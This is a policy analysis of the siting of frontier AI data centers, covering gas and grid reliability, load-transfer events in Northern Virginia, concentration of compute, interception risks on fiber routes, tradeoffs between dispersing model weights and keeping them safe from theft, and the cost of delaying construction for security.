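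The turbines can also share a weakness. According to Cleanview, Crusoe has ordered 29 units of one model, though it hasn't said how many are for Abilene. Having several units protects a site if one breaks down, but a design fault could affect them all, and they would draw on the same supply of spare parts. Brookings warns that on-site generation in general depends on gas and turbines, which are in tight supply.

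### Winter fuel

In February 2021, a long spell of extreme cold cut Texas gas production by almost half, just as demand for heating rose. Wells and pipes froze, and so did equipment at many power plants. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut as much as 20 gigawatts of demand to prevent a total collapse. Some of the cuts hit gas wells and processing plants that needed electricity, which reduced the fuel supply further. More than 4.5 million homes lost power, many for days, and the state counted 246 deaths.

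The cold that week affected the grid and the gas supply at once, and each one's failure made the other's worse. A data center with a grid connection and gas turbines would have had less diverse power than it had seemed to have before.

Texas has since made the system sturdier. A 2021 law requires power plants and the more important gas facilities to prepare for cold weather, and the state inspects them. Regulators have also mapped the gas facilities that should keep their electricity in an emergency. The smallest wells are exempt. Developers have added more than 10 gigawatts of batteries to the grid, although most can run for only a few hours. ERCOT got through cold spells in December 2022 and January 2024 without ordering blackouts, but neither was as long or severe as the one in 2021.

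Data centers are also adding to winter demand for gas. Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025) reports an agreement to deliver about 900 million cubic feet a day to three Oracle data centers. Energy Transfer is adding 7 billion cubic feet of storage, partly to protect data centers against "freeze-offs," when cold weather reduces gas output. The extra storage could supply those three sites for about eight days if nobody else used it, but Energy Transfer has also agreed to supply Hyperion and a third developer's campus near San Marcos, Texas.

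A 2025 Texas law lets ERCOT direct new large customers to reduce their demand or switch to backup power in a grid emergency. That frees electricity for homes, but a site with gas backup would then start its turbines when gas was likely to be scarcest. A developer should therefore ask for firm delivery rights, which put it ahead of customers with interruptible contracts. It should also find out which wells, storage sites and compressors the supply depends on, because a firm contract may provide compensation for undelivered gas but can't guarantee that the turbines will have fuel.

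### Failures in 2025 and 2026

| Date | What failed | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | North Hyde substation, London | Heathrow airport closed; nearby data centers reportedly used their own generators | Most of a day |
| March 2025 | Utility power, then backup batteries, at a Google site in Columbus, Ohio | Cloud services in one zone failed or slowed | About 6 hours |
| September 2025 | Several undersea cables in the Red Sea | Slower Microsoft cloud traffic through the Middle East | About a day; cable repairs took weeks |
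| Early 2026 | Liquid-cooling equipment at Abilene, in winter weather | Several buildings went offline | Several days |

One of the London substation's three large transformers caught fire, the one beside it shut down within half an hour, and the whole substation then lost power. The Red Sea cables belonged to different groups of companies but ran through the same narrow waters. Microsoft could reroute its traffic, so its customers recovered long before the cables were repaired.

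A backup supply is useful only if the equipment that switches to it works. At Columbus, the loss of utility power should have caused only a brief switch to generators, but the batteries meant to supply power during the switch failed.

The Abilene outage is the only case here from a frontier AI campus, and Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* describes it only briefly. The weather disrupted cooling equipment on the site, so a second power line or pipeline would not have prevented the outage. No pipeline failure is widely known to have shut down a large AI data center, but this is weak reassurance because few such sites have depended on their own gas plants for more than a winter or two.

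### Who can listen along the route

Fiber routes also affect confidentiality. *New Requirements and Challenges of Network Link Security*, by Cheng, Wang and Yang, engineers from China Mobile, shows that an eavesdropper can bend a fiber so that some light leaks out, then convert that light into a readable signal. Longer routes give an eavesdropper more places to try this. A long-distance cable also needs an amplifier roughly every 50 miles, so a 1,000-mile route has about 20 equipment huts, most of them unstaffed and far from the data center's guards.

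Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its volume or timing, which might reveal when a developer is moving a large model between sites. A spy can also record encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it years later. This matters less for model weights than for diplomatic secrets, because a model loses much of its value once better ones appear.

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) requires two encryption devices in a row on every link between secure facilities, each from a different supplier, so that one flaw or hidden backdoor is unlikely to defeat both. The draft also calls for physically protected cable routes over short distances, but hundreds of miles of cable can't be guarded in the same way.

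Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a long link can be secure against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices. The draft limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so a developer must carry weights between enclaves on encrypted drives, which makes the sites depend on couriers and roads as well. As a speculative example, the draft suggests that sites training one model together might exchange updates this way once a day.

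A second fiber route makes a site harder to cut off but gives spies more cable to tap. It is usually worth adding at a site that serves users, because an outage costs money immediately and the traffic should be encrypted anyway. An isolated training site has much less reason to add one, because it can keep working through a fiber cut as long as its data is already on site.

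## Concentration of compute in a few places

Compute, or computing capacity, is geographically concentrated when a large share of it is close enough together that one local event could affect that entire share. How close that is depends on the event, since a fire may not spread beyond one building but a blackout can cover several states.

The table shows concentration at four scales, with capacities from Epoch AI's site database and *Google New Albany* (2026). One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

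| Scale | Example | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | What could affect all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.5 million | A fire, a tornado or the loss of a substation |
| Metropolitan cluster | Meta's and Google's sites in New Albany, Ohio | 1.1 million | A regional storm or a fault on a nearby power line |
| Grid region | PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states | At least 1.9 million | A blackout or a shortage of generation |
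| Country | United States | 72% of the world total | A new law, a trade restriction or a war |

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are within roughly 10 kilometers of each other. Meta's and Google's sites in New Albany therefore count separately, although one storm could hit both. Amazon and Microsoft also have sites there.

A developer's compute can be spread out on one scale and concentrated on another. For example, Anthropic uses large sites in Indiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, which are in three grid regions but under one national government. A developer with a single campus is completely concentrated on all four scales, even if that campus holds only a small share of the world's compute.

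### Shared owners and shared software

Ownership of compute is also concentrated, which creates different risks from geographic concentration. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A court order or a bankruptcy could affect all of one company's sites, however far apart they are, while a tornado in New Albany could damage the property of four competing companies.

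Software can also make distant machines fail together. If a failure would still have happened with the same equipment spread over several distant states, location was not the cause.

An outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region in October 2025 lasted more than 14 hours and disrupted many services, including the messaging app Signal, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). It began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. InfoQ (2025) traces the failure to a hidden defect in the automated system that managed DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into a network address. Two copies of an updating program interfered with each other and left the entry for the Virginia database empty. Other software could no longer find the database, although its servers were still running.

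The database errors lasted less than three hours, but the effects spread to other systems. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes three periods of trouble, including connection errors that continued in some load balancers until the following afternoon.

The outage is very weak evidence about the risks of building in Virginia, because it was caused by software rather than a failed power line or a flood. The region's buildings would have failed in the same way if Amazon had spread them from Maine to Florida but run them with the same software. A competitor's data center across the road had no reason to fail.

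The outage shows the danger of relying on one software region. A customer with a working copy in Oregon could have switched to it, provided the copy did not depend on services in Virginia. That protection was incomplete, because Amazon used the same automation in its other regions, and turned it off worldwide after the outage.

### How concentrated AI compute is

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares rely on customs records, which makes China's less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

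The five largest known sites are all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents | Grid region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | Tennessee Valley Authority |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | ERCOT |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | PJM |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | PJM |
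| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | Southern Company |

In November 2025, 13 large US sites held about 15% of the world's AI compute, or 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The five largest sites, listed in the table, now have a combined 4.9 million. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total has since grown 2.5-fold a year, and new chips take three months to install, about 40 million were in use by December 2026. By this rough estimate, the five sites hold about 12% of the world's AI compute, and Colossus 2 alone holds nearly 4%.

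The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest site's power capacity has doubled more slowly, every 10 months, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this trend and the growth trend for the largest site both continued, the largest site's share of the world total would rise by about 30% a year. But the trend for the largest site is based on only 10 record-holders. When Epoch AI varied the data to account for likely errors, most estimates of that site's growth fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Its share could therefore be rising quickly or hardly changing.

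The largest site's share of total capacity will probably fall next year. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, while total capacity keeps growing. Larger campuses should follow, including Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Fairwater will have nearly 2,300 megawatts of computing equipment in 2028.

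All these figures come from an incomplete database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 30% and 79%. In March its estimated coverage was 26%. The database is most likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts and sites outside the United States, so it is fairly reliable for identifying the largest campuses but less useful for comparing countries or states. Texas has 15 of the listed sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each, but these counts partly reflect where Epoch AI has looked.

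The estimates for individual sites are also rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 differ by less than that, so either site could use more power than the other.

### The Northern Virginia load transfers

Northern Virginia has the world's greatest concentration of data centers of all kinds, though none of the five largest AI sites is there. Loudoun County alone has about 250, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*. These data centers provide the best evidence of how neighboring sites can disturb the grid they share.

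A load transfer happens when a data center detects a disturbance on the grid and automatically switches to its own backup power. On July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025, many data centers in the area did this at once. PJM, which operates the regional grid, estimates that about 1,500 megawatts of load transferred each time, although a figure of about 1,800 has also been reported for the second event.

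A much larger transfer followed on July 22, 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented preliminary findings from PJM alongside those of Dominion, the local utility. They show how a failed connection on one power line grew into a disturbance of nearly 4,000 megawatts in about 90 seconds:

1. At 7:56:09 a.m., a wire on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. Wrongly tightened bolts had apparently caused the sleeve to overheat. The loose wire caused a short circuit, which made the voltage dip nearby.
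2. Circuit breakers disconnected the line within about a twentieth of a second. Automatic equipment then switched it back on, because many faults, such as those from lightning, disappear by themselves. This one had not, so each attempt caused another short circuit and another dip.
3. By 7:56:33, data centers using 2,970 megawatts had switched to backup power.
4. The voltage then rose too high. Heavy current lowers the voltage along power lines, and utilities install capacitors to push it back up. The current had suddenly dropped, but many of the capacitors were still connected.
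5. At 7:57:40, data centers using another 1,099 megawatts switched to backup power.
6. More capacitors disconnected, and over the next two minutes operators connected equipment that lowers the voltage.

PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage that followed the first. Dominion's timeline also shows two more attempts to switch the line back on, 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave, so further voltage dips may have contributed.

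The grid also had far more generation than it needed, which raised its frequency from the normal 60 hertz to 60.092. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, and Dominion found that the line's protective equipment had worked as designed.

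Published totals for the event run from about 3,000 to 3,800 megawatts, partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| First wave only | 2,970 |
| Fall in demand across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 | 3,779 |
| Fall in demand in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 to 13,579 | 3,869 |
| Both waves added together | 4,069 |

Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, gives roughly 3,000 megawatts, which matches the first wave and fits an early PJM statement of "more than 3 GW" that Owens (2026) repeats. PJM's later figure of about 3,800 megawatts is close to the net fall in its total demand, which includes customers who happened to turn equipment on or off during the same minute. The two waves add up to more than this net fall, perhaps because some data centers had already reconnected or because other customers were using more power.

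### Why many sites act as one

Grid operators are used to customers switching off at different times for unrelated reasons. If 60 data centers of 50 megawatts each had an independent 2% chance of leaving the grid during a given fault, the average loss would be 60 megawatts, and losing all 3,000 megawatts would be practically impossible.

Data centers with the same protection settings do not disconnect from the grid independently. Suppose a fault lowers the voltage to 80% of normal at 60 sites that together draw 3,000 megawatts. If the sites are set to disconnect at voltages spread evenly between 60% and 90% of normal, a third of them disconnect and the grid loses 1,000 megawatts of demand. If every site is set to disconnect at 85%, the grid loses all 3,000 megawatts, as if a single customer using the output of three nuclear reactors had disconnected.

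Similar settings are common because data centers buy backup equipment from the same few manufacturers and follow the same industry guidance on what computers can tolerate. Investigators found that, in the July 2024 event, equipment at some sites counted voltage dips and switched to backup after three within a minute. Repeated attempts to reconnect a line can easily cause three dips. This may also have happened in July 2026, when the first wave came after several dips in 24 seconds, but the preliminary findings don't include which settings were responsible.

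The sites' location and equipment settings both mattered. A single line fault could not have lowered the voltage at 60 sites in 60 cities, and 60 neighboring sites with more tolerant equipment would have stayed connected. Changing settings is much easier than moving buildings. Owens describes a large industrial plant on the Texas coast that repeatedly cut its demand by 400 to 700 megawatts when nearby lines had faults. Its performance improved after engineers adjusted its motor drives and internal controls.

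PJM has had the same problem with wind and solar farms, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the July 2026 event that the data centers "should not disconnect from the grid" for a fault that clears normally.

A cautious setting makes sense to an individual owner with billions of dollars of equipment to protect, because other grid users bear much of the harm when a data center suddenly disconnects. Frontier AI developers may have more reason to stay connected. Epoch AI notes that the largest AI data centers increasingly have far less backup power than they need at full load. A campus that disconnected during every minor dip would interrupt its own training.

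### The May 2026 alert and the rules to follow

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. On May 4, 2026, it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about data centers and other large computing sites. This was the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that drops and swings in these sites' demand happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react.

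The alert lists seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators, including modeling these sites, testing them before connection and recording how they behave. The actions are not mandatory. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) says recipients had to answer 33 questions by August 3 but face no penalty for failing to carry out the actions.

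On July 16, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by December 31, 2026. NERC also plans to bring data centers under its authority. Its original proposal covered sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). A later draft raised these thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, which would still cover any frontier campus with an ordinary grid connection.

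The first standards will cover connection requirements and the data that planners need for their models. They will not include a ride-through requirement, which sets how large a voltage dip a data center must tolerate before it may disconnect. That rule is expected in 2027. Henry reports that a draft NERC paper recommends starting from requirements recently adopted in Texas, which also cover how quickly a site may return to the grid. Returning too quickly could cause another disturbance.

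Developers are connecting gigawatt-scale campuses before any national rule requires them to stay connected during grid disturbances. PJM's David Souder argues that such requirements need to be in place before a site connects. A developer could ask for settings that tolerate these disturbances in its equipment contracts now, which would probably cost less than changing a finished campus in 2028.

### Whether dispersal is safer

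Spreading AI compute over several sites protects against losing all of it at once, but each extra copy of the model weights is another that could be stolen.

Suppose each site has a 2% chance of a theft in any year, and thefts at different sites are independent. With five sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%.

Suppose each site also has a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that destroys its copy of the weights. The developer loses the model only if all the copies are gone. For five independent sites, the yearly chance of that is 0.02^5, about one in 300 million. The last column of the table adds a shared cause, such as a war or a faulty software update, with a 0.1% yearly chance of destroying every copy.

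| Sites with a copy | At least one theft | All copies lost, independent disasters | All copies lost, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.04% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.0000003% | 0.10% |

When one disaster can destroy several sites, adding a second site makes losing the model about 15 times less likely. Adding three more reduces the risk only slightly and more than doubles the chance of theft. The best protection against loss is therefore a second copy in a place unlikely to be hit by the same disaster as the first. The Gulf availability zones were too close together to provide that protection in a war.

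Thefts from different sites may not be independent either. If all five sites run the same software, a hacker who gets into one may get into the others, but stealing more copies of the same model does little extra harm. In the extreme case, where any flaw that opens one site opens them all, the chance of a theft stays at 2%. Dispersal could also be riskier than the table shows if the developer has to divide its best guards and engineers among more sites. If each site's yearly risk rose to 3%, the chance of at least one theft among the five would be 14%. To keep the total at 2%, each site would need a yearly risk of only 0.4%.

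A developer can back up its weights without keeping a second working copy, by storing encrypted weights at a distant site and the key elsewhere. A thief would then have to steal both. Many of the developer's other sites can run smaller or less sensitive models, so it can disperse its chips without dispersing its most valuable weights.

Unlike the weights, the chips cannot be copied. A developer with all its chips at one site has a 2% chance each year of losing them all. If it divides them equally among five sites, it has a 9.6% chance of losing at least one site, but would usually lose only a fifth of its capacity. The average loss is 2% a year in both cases. Spreading the chips out still helps a company that could survive losing a fifth of them but not all of them.

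### One facility per weight enclave

The draft SL5 standard limits how far a developer can spread the training of its most sensitive models across sites, because it confines each weight enclave to a single facility and caps outgoing data.

Training across two sites normally needs a very fast connection between them. Each site processes different data and calculates how to adjust the model's weights. The sites then combine their adjustments before starting the next step. Without compression, each site sends one adjustment for every weight, so each transfer is about as large as the model itself.

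The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. If training sites must exchange a file of that size at every step, and a step takes 10 seconds, the connection between them must carry about 1.6 terabits per second. An attacker who controlled that connection could copy the entire model in 10 seconds.

If the enclave could send out only 100 megabits per second, the theft would take almost two days, which gives the developer time to notice. One exchange of adjustments would take just as long. (The figure of 100 megabits is only an illustration.)

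If the sites trained separately and exchanged adjustments only every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, they would still need 3.2 gigabits per second, 32 times the limit. Even a daily exchange would need almost twice the limit. Compression could make the files considerably smaller, but nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model trained with such rare, compressed exchanges would be as good as one trained in a single place.

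The SL5 rule would barely limit most developers today. Epoch AI says that joining several campuses into one training cluster is uncommon and has been demonstrated only below frontier scale. The rule could matter more in 2027, when a developer that wants a larger run than Colossus 2 can support may have to combine sites. OpenAI uses both Abilene and Microsoft's Atlanta campus, which together have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Under the rule, its largest run could use at most the 1 million at Abilene, and fewer if that campus counted as more than one facility.

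A company that wants both SL5 protection and larger training runs therefore has to build larger campuses, which increases concentration at the smallest scale. Couriers can still take checkpoints to a distant second enclave, but with one trip a day, the company could lose a day or more of training if the main campus were destroyed.

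## Security against cheap and early power

A developer might have to choose between a site beside a public road that can get power in 2028 and a better-protected site that can get it three months later. The developer would have to estimate what the delay would cost and how much harm the added protection would prevent.

### Current waits and prices

Published figures rarely cover the whole time to power, from choosing a site to having enough electricity there. Some cover only the wait for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure from when a company announces a project or breaks ground to when the first chips run, which leaves out the earlier work of finding land and getting planning permission.

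| Place | Wait | What the wait covers | Industrial electricity price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2–4 years | Grid connection | 6.1 cents |
| Northern Virginia | 3–7 years | Grid connection | 9.0 cents (all of Virginia) |
| United States | 24 months | Announcement or groundbreaking to first chips | 8.1 cents |
| Britain | 34 months | Same | Roughly 30 cents |
| Germany | 42 months | Same | Roughly 20 cents |

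ASHRAE is the source for Texas and for the lower figure for northern Virginia. The upper Virginia figure is the average wait for 100 megawatts, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. The US prices are 2024 averages from EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. The European prices are approximate recent averages, and the heaviest users often pay less.

Before the war with Iran, the UAE was the fastest of the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared, at 22 months. For US projects, they estimate 18 months with on-site power and 30 months with grid power. The 20 projects they could date were about five months faster on average, but the researchers expect longer waits for future projects as demand grows.

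The length of the queue is a poor guide to how long a project will wait. In June 2026 large customers had asked to connect 438 gigawatts of demand in Texas, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Many of those projects will never be built. James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, blamed inflated queues on speculation by developers (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers withdraw two-thirds of requests when they have to pay.

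Developers also tend to expect power too soon. In Bloom Energy's *2026 Data Center Power Report* (2026), utilities expected to deliver power 1.5 to 2 years later than developers expected to receive it. Bloom sells on-site power systems, so it benefits from pessimism about the grid. But if the gap is close to that large, a safer site with a firm connection date could easily get power before a supposedly faster one.

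Electricity prices have risen since 2024. The average US industrial price reached 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, up 7.3% in a year, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Facilities Dive (2026) reported that average prices across all customers rose 26.3% in Virginia and 21.9% in Ohio in the year to February. New data centers may face further charges. A Virginia tariff makes large customers pay 85% of transmission capacity costs while their demand is still growing, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

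### What a month's delay costs

Estimates for one gigawatt differ more than tenfold, mainly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Rent that a landlord would have received | About $0.15 billion |
| Fall in the data center's lifetime value | $0.5–0.6 billion |
| Cost of owning and running the site | About $0.7 billion |
| Revenue at ordinary prices | $0.7–2 billion |
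| Revenue at the highest prices for scarce computing | Up to $4.2 billion |
| Revenue from selling a leading model's output | More than $8 billion |

The estimate of lost lifetime value comes from the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In that model, a 100-megawatt US data center earns nearly $200 million a month at first, but a year's delay lowers its lifetime value by only $550 million because much of the revenue still arrives later and the developer can also postpone buying the chips. The table multiplies their figures by ten, which assumes that a gigawatt site has the same economics per megawatt.

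A delay costs more if the chips have already arrived but cannot run. Epoch AI estimates that a typical gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and operate, or about $0.7 billion a month. The monthly cost would be about $1.1 billion if the chips lasted three years, and $0.6 billion if they lasted seven.

*Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, by occamedge, gives the lowest revenue estimate and also estimates the landlord's lost rent. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the highest estimates, saying that buyers pay up to $50 billion a year for a gigawatt available soon and that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from one. These are revenues before costs, but they show why a developer short of computing capacity might refuse even a brief delay.

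The consultancy CRA (2025) reached a much lower figure, calculating that waiting a year for cheaper generating capacity would be worthwhile if the cost fell by $450 per kilowatt. That is $450 million for a gigawatt, less than most of the monthly figures in the table. CRA assumed a capital cost of $12 million per megawatt, which is close to the cost of an AI site without its chips.

Payments for speed are rarely public. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, by ambitioncapital, reports, citing a federal filing, that the data-center company QTS paid $55.1 million to bring one project forward by four months. The payment is a minimum estimate of what those four months were worth to QTS.

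A reasonable working figure for the cost of delay to an AI developer is $0.8 billion a month. Within the United States, choosing a site with cheaper power saves little by comparison. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a gigawatt site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds $71 million to the annual bill. Choosing Virginia over Texas would have added about $200 million a year at 2024 prices, roughly the cost of eight days of delay. But paying the British price instead of the US average would add more than $1.5 billion a year, roughly the cost of two months of delay.

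### The break-even rule

A developer should accept a delay if the loss it can expect to prevent is greater than the cost of waiting:

reduction in yearly risk × years × size of the loss > months of delay × monthly cost

Suppose a safer site takes three months longer and lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophic loss by one percentage point for five years, roughly the life of the chips. At $0.8 billion a month, the delay costs $2.4 billion. The safer site lowers the total chance of the loss by 5 percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed $2.4 billion ÷ 0.05 = $48 billion.

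If the developer bears only a third of the loss, the total loss must exceed $144 billion before the developer saves money by delaying.

| Monthly cost of delay | Cost of three months | Break-even loss | Break-even if the developer bears a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |
| $0.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $48 billion | $144 billion |
| $2 billion | $6 billion | $120 billion | $360 billion |
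| $4 billion | $12 billion | $240 billion | $720 billion |

The rule is approximate because it doesn't discount future losses or account for the small chance of two disasters at one site. The threshold also depends heavily on how long the safer location helps. If it helped for 15 years, the threshold would fall from $48 billion to $16 billion.

Few natural hazards justify a delay this long. If a site has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $1 billion of damage, avoiding that risk is worth $50 million over five years, which is less than the cost of two days' delay. Raising the transformers would usually be better than waiting.

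Even the earthquake risk in Memphis does not clearly justify waiting. Based on the USGS estimate, a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes has about a 0.7–1% chance of happening over five years. A three-month delay to avoid that risk would be worthwhile only if the earthquakes would cause a loss of more than roughly $230–330 billion, at least five times the cost of a gigawatt site.

A theft of model weights could in principle cause a loss that large, especially if a hostile state used the model in a war or for cyberattacks. But nobody can reliably estimate how likely such a theft is, or how much a different location would reduce the risk. If the safer site lowered the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points instead of one, the break-even loss would be $480 billion. The rule is still useful because applying it requires a security team to state how much protection it expects the safer site to provide.

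### Do developers underinvest?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argues that companies are likely to spend too little on security because they do not pay for all the harm a breach would cause to competitors and national security. On the assumptions above, a company would decline to delay for better security, even though the delay would be worthwhile overall, when the total loss from a breach is between $48 billion and $144 billion.

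Suppose the loss would be $90 billion. Reducing its chance by 5 percentage points would be worth $4.5 billion to society as a whole, more than the $2.4 billion cost of the delay. The developer's share of that benefit is only $1.5 billion, so it would choose the faster site. The delay would not be worthwhile for society if the loss were below $48 billion, and the developer would accept it without outside pressure if the loss were above $144 billion.

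The gap could be wider than this, because some of the cost of delay is business that moves to a competitor. The developer loses that money, but its customers still get served. If society lost only $0.8 billion of the $2.4 billion, the delay would be worthwhile for society whenever the possible harm exceeded $16 billion.

The argument is much stronger for theft than for physical damage. The owner and its insurer pay for a building and chips damaged by a tornado, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, and much of the harm may fall on people who never used its products. The one-third share is an assumption, though, and IAPS's argument does not establish the real share.

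Low spending on security would not by itself show that operators undervalue it. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Security Survey 2025*, which had over 980 respondents, found that fewer than half of operators had a dedicated cybersecurity team, but some may run small sites that don't need one. The survey was also the first in which operators put the cost of their worst incidents above $50 million, which is about the cost of delaying a gigawatt data center by two days.

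A company's reputation gives it some reason to protect the public, but only if the public learns about breaches. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023, because it believed the attacker had no link to a foreign government. Compulsory reporting would make reputation a stronger incentive.

Insurance can make it more expensive to build in dangerous places. One estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of cover after the fighting began, 19 times the earlier price. At that rate, insuring a $44 billion site would cost $2.2 billion a year, nearly as much as a three-month delay. Insurers also offered less cover, so a developer probably couldn't insure the whole site. Insurance also can't restore the secrecy of stolen model weights.

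Customers may demand better protection, but they can't easily judge it from outside. IAPS recommends a security standard for AI data centers partly so that companies can show customers, investors and insurers how well they protect their sites.

The most serious objection to waiting is that a rival may get ahead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that earlier computing capacity helps a developer build better models, which bring in customers and speed up further research. If a careful developer falls behind a careless one, the world's most capable model may end up at a less secure site. But every developer can use this argument to justify haste, and a thief who copies the weights could erase in a day the lead gained from the faster site. The objection would be much weaker if all leading developers had to meet the same requirements.

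### What costs more later

IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some measures are possible only at the start. The head of a security company makes a similar point about physical protection in TechRadar's *We're building the most critical infrastructure of our lifetimes*. Neither estimates the savings. For AI data centers, much of the extra cost of adding security later probably comes from lost computing time.

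Suppose a gigawatt campus has eight halls, each losing $100 million for every month it is closed. Adding radio shielding to a running hall takes three months, so upgrading all eight costs $2.4 billion in lost time. Installing the same shielding during construction delays each hall by two weeks, which costs $400 million in total. The retrofit is six times as expensive, before counting materials and the risk of damaging the equipment. These durations are assumptions, and some existing halls may be impossible to shield properly.

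A developer may never need the shielding, so installing it early could also waste money. With these numbers, early installation is worthwhile if the chance of needing the shielding later is greater than one in six. The chance is probably that high for a hall that will run the most sensitive models, but it may not be for one that will only run small public models.

| Measure | Extra cost of adding it to a running site |
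|---|---|
| Guards, cameras and access rules | Little or none |
| Wall around the transformers | Small, because the halls keep running |
| Raised transformers | Reduced power while crews move each one, unless a spare can take over |
| Radio shielding | About six times the lost computing time in the example |
| Different location | About $14 billion per gigawatt for a new site, even if the owner moves all the chips |

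Epoch AI estimates that a site costs $14 billion apart from its IT hardware, almost six times the cost of a three-month delay at the beginning. The old site could keep running while the owner built the new one, and the owner might be able to sell or reuse the old buildings. But construction would take at least a year, during which the weights would stay exposed.

### Why developers chose four real sites

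Public explanations for large AI sites mostly concern power and speed.

Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, said West Texas's abundant, cheap wind power attracted it. The energy company Lancium already controlled the land and was preparing it for large computing sites. The city also offered generous property tax reductions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the project got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and that the first phase was running 13 to 16 months after work began.

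**Memphis.** Elon Musk said in February 2025 that xAI had expected a new data center to take 18 to 24 months, so it looked for an empty factory instead. It found a former Electrolux plant in Memphis and built the first Colossus there. The company used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. It later built the larger Colossus 2 nearby.

Amazon and Indiana officials emphasized jobs and investment when they announced the New Carlisle campus in 2024, and the state offered tax incentives. Regulators considered the air permits during construction, and nearly 500 megawatts were online within 18 months. Cheap power was probably not the main attraction, since Indiana's average industrial electricity price was a third higher than Texas's, according to EIA's *2024 Total Electric Industry- Average Retail Price (cents/kWh)*.

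**Richland Parish.** Meta praised the Louisiana site's infrastructure, its reliable grid and the state's business climate.

None of these explanations includes protection from spies or attackers as a reason. This is weak evidence that the companies ignored security, because they have good reason not to discuss it in public. Air permits wouldn't include it either, since they deal with emissions. But the stated reasons are believable, because power or a usable building was available early at the first three sites.

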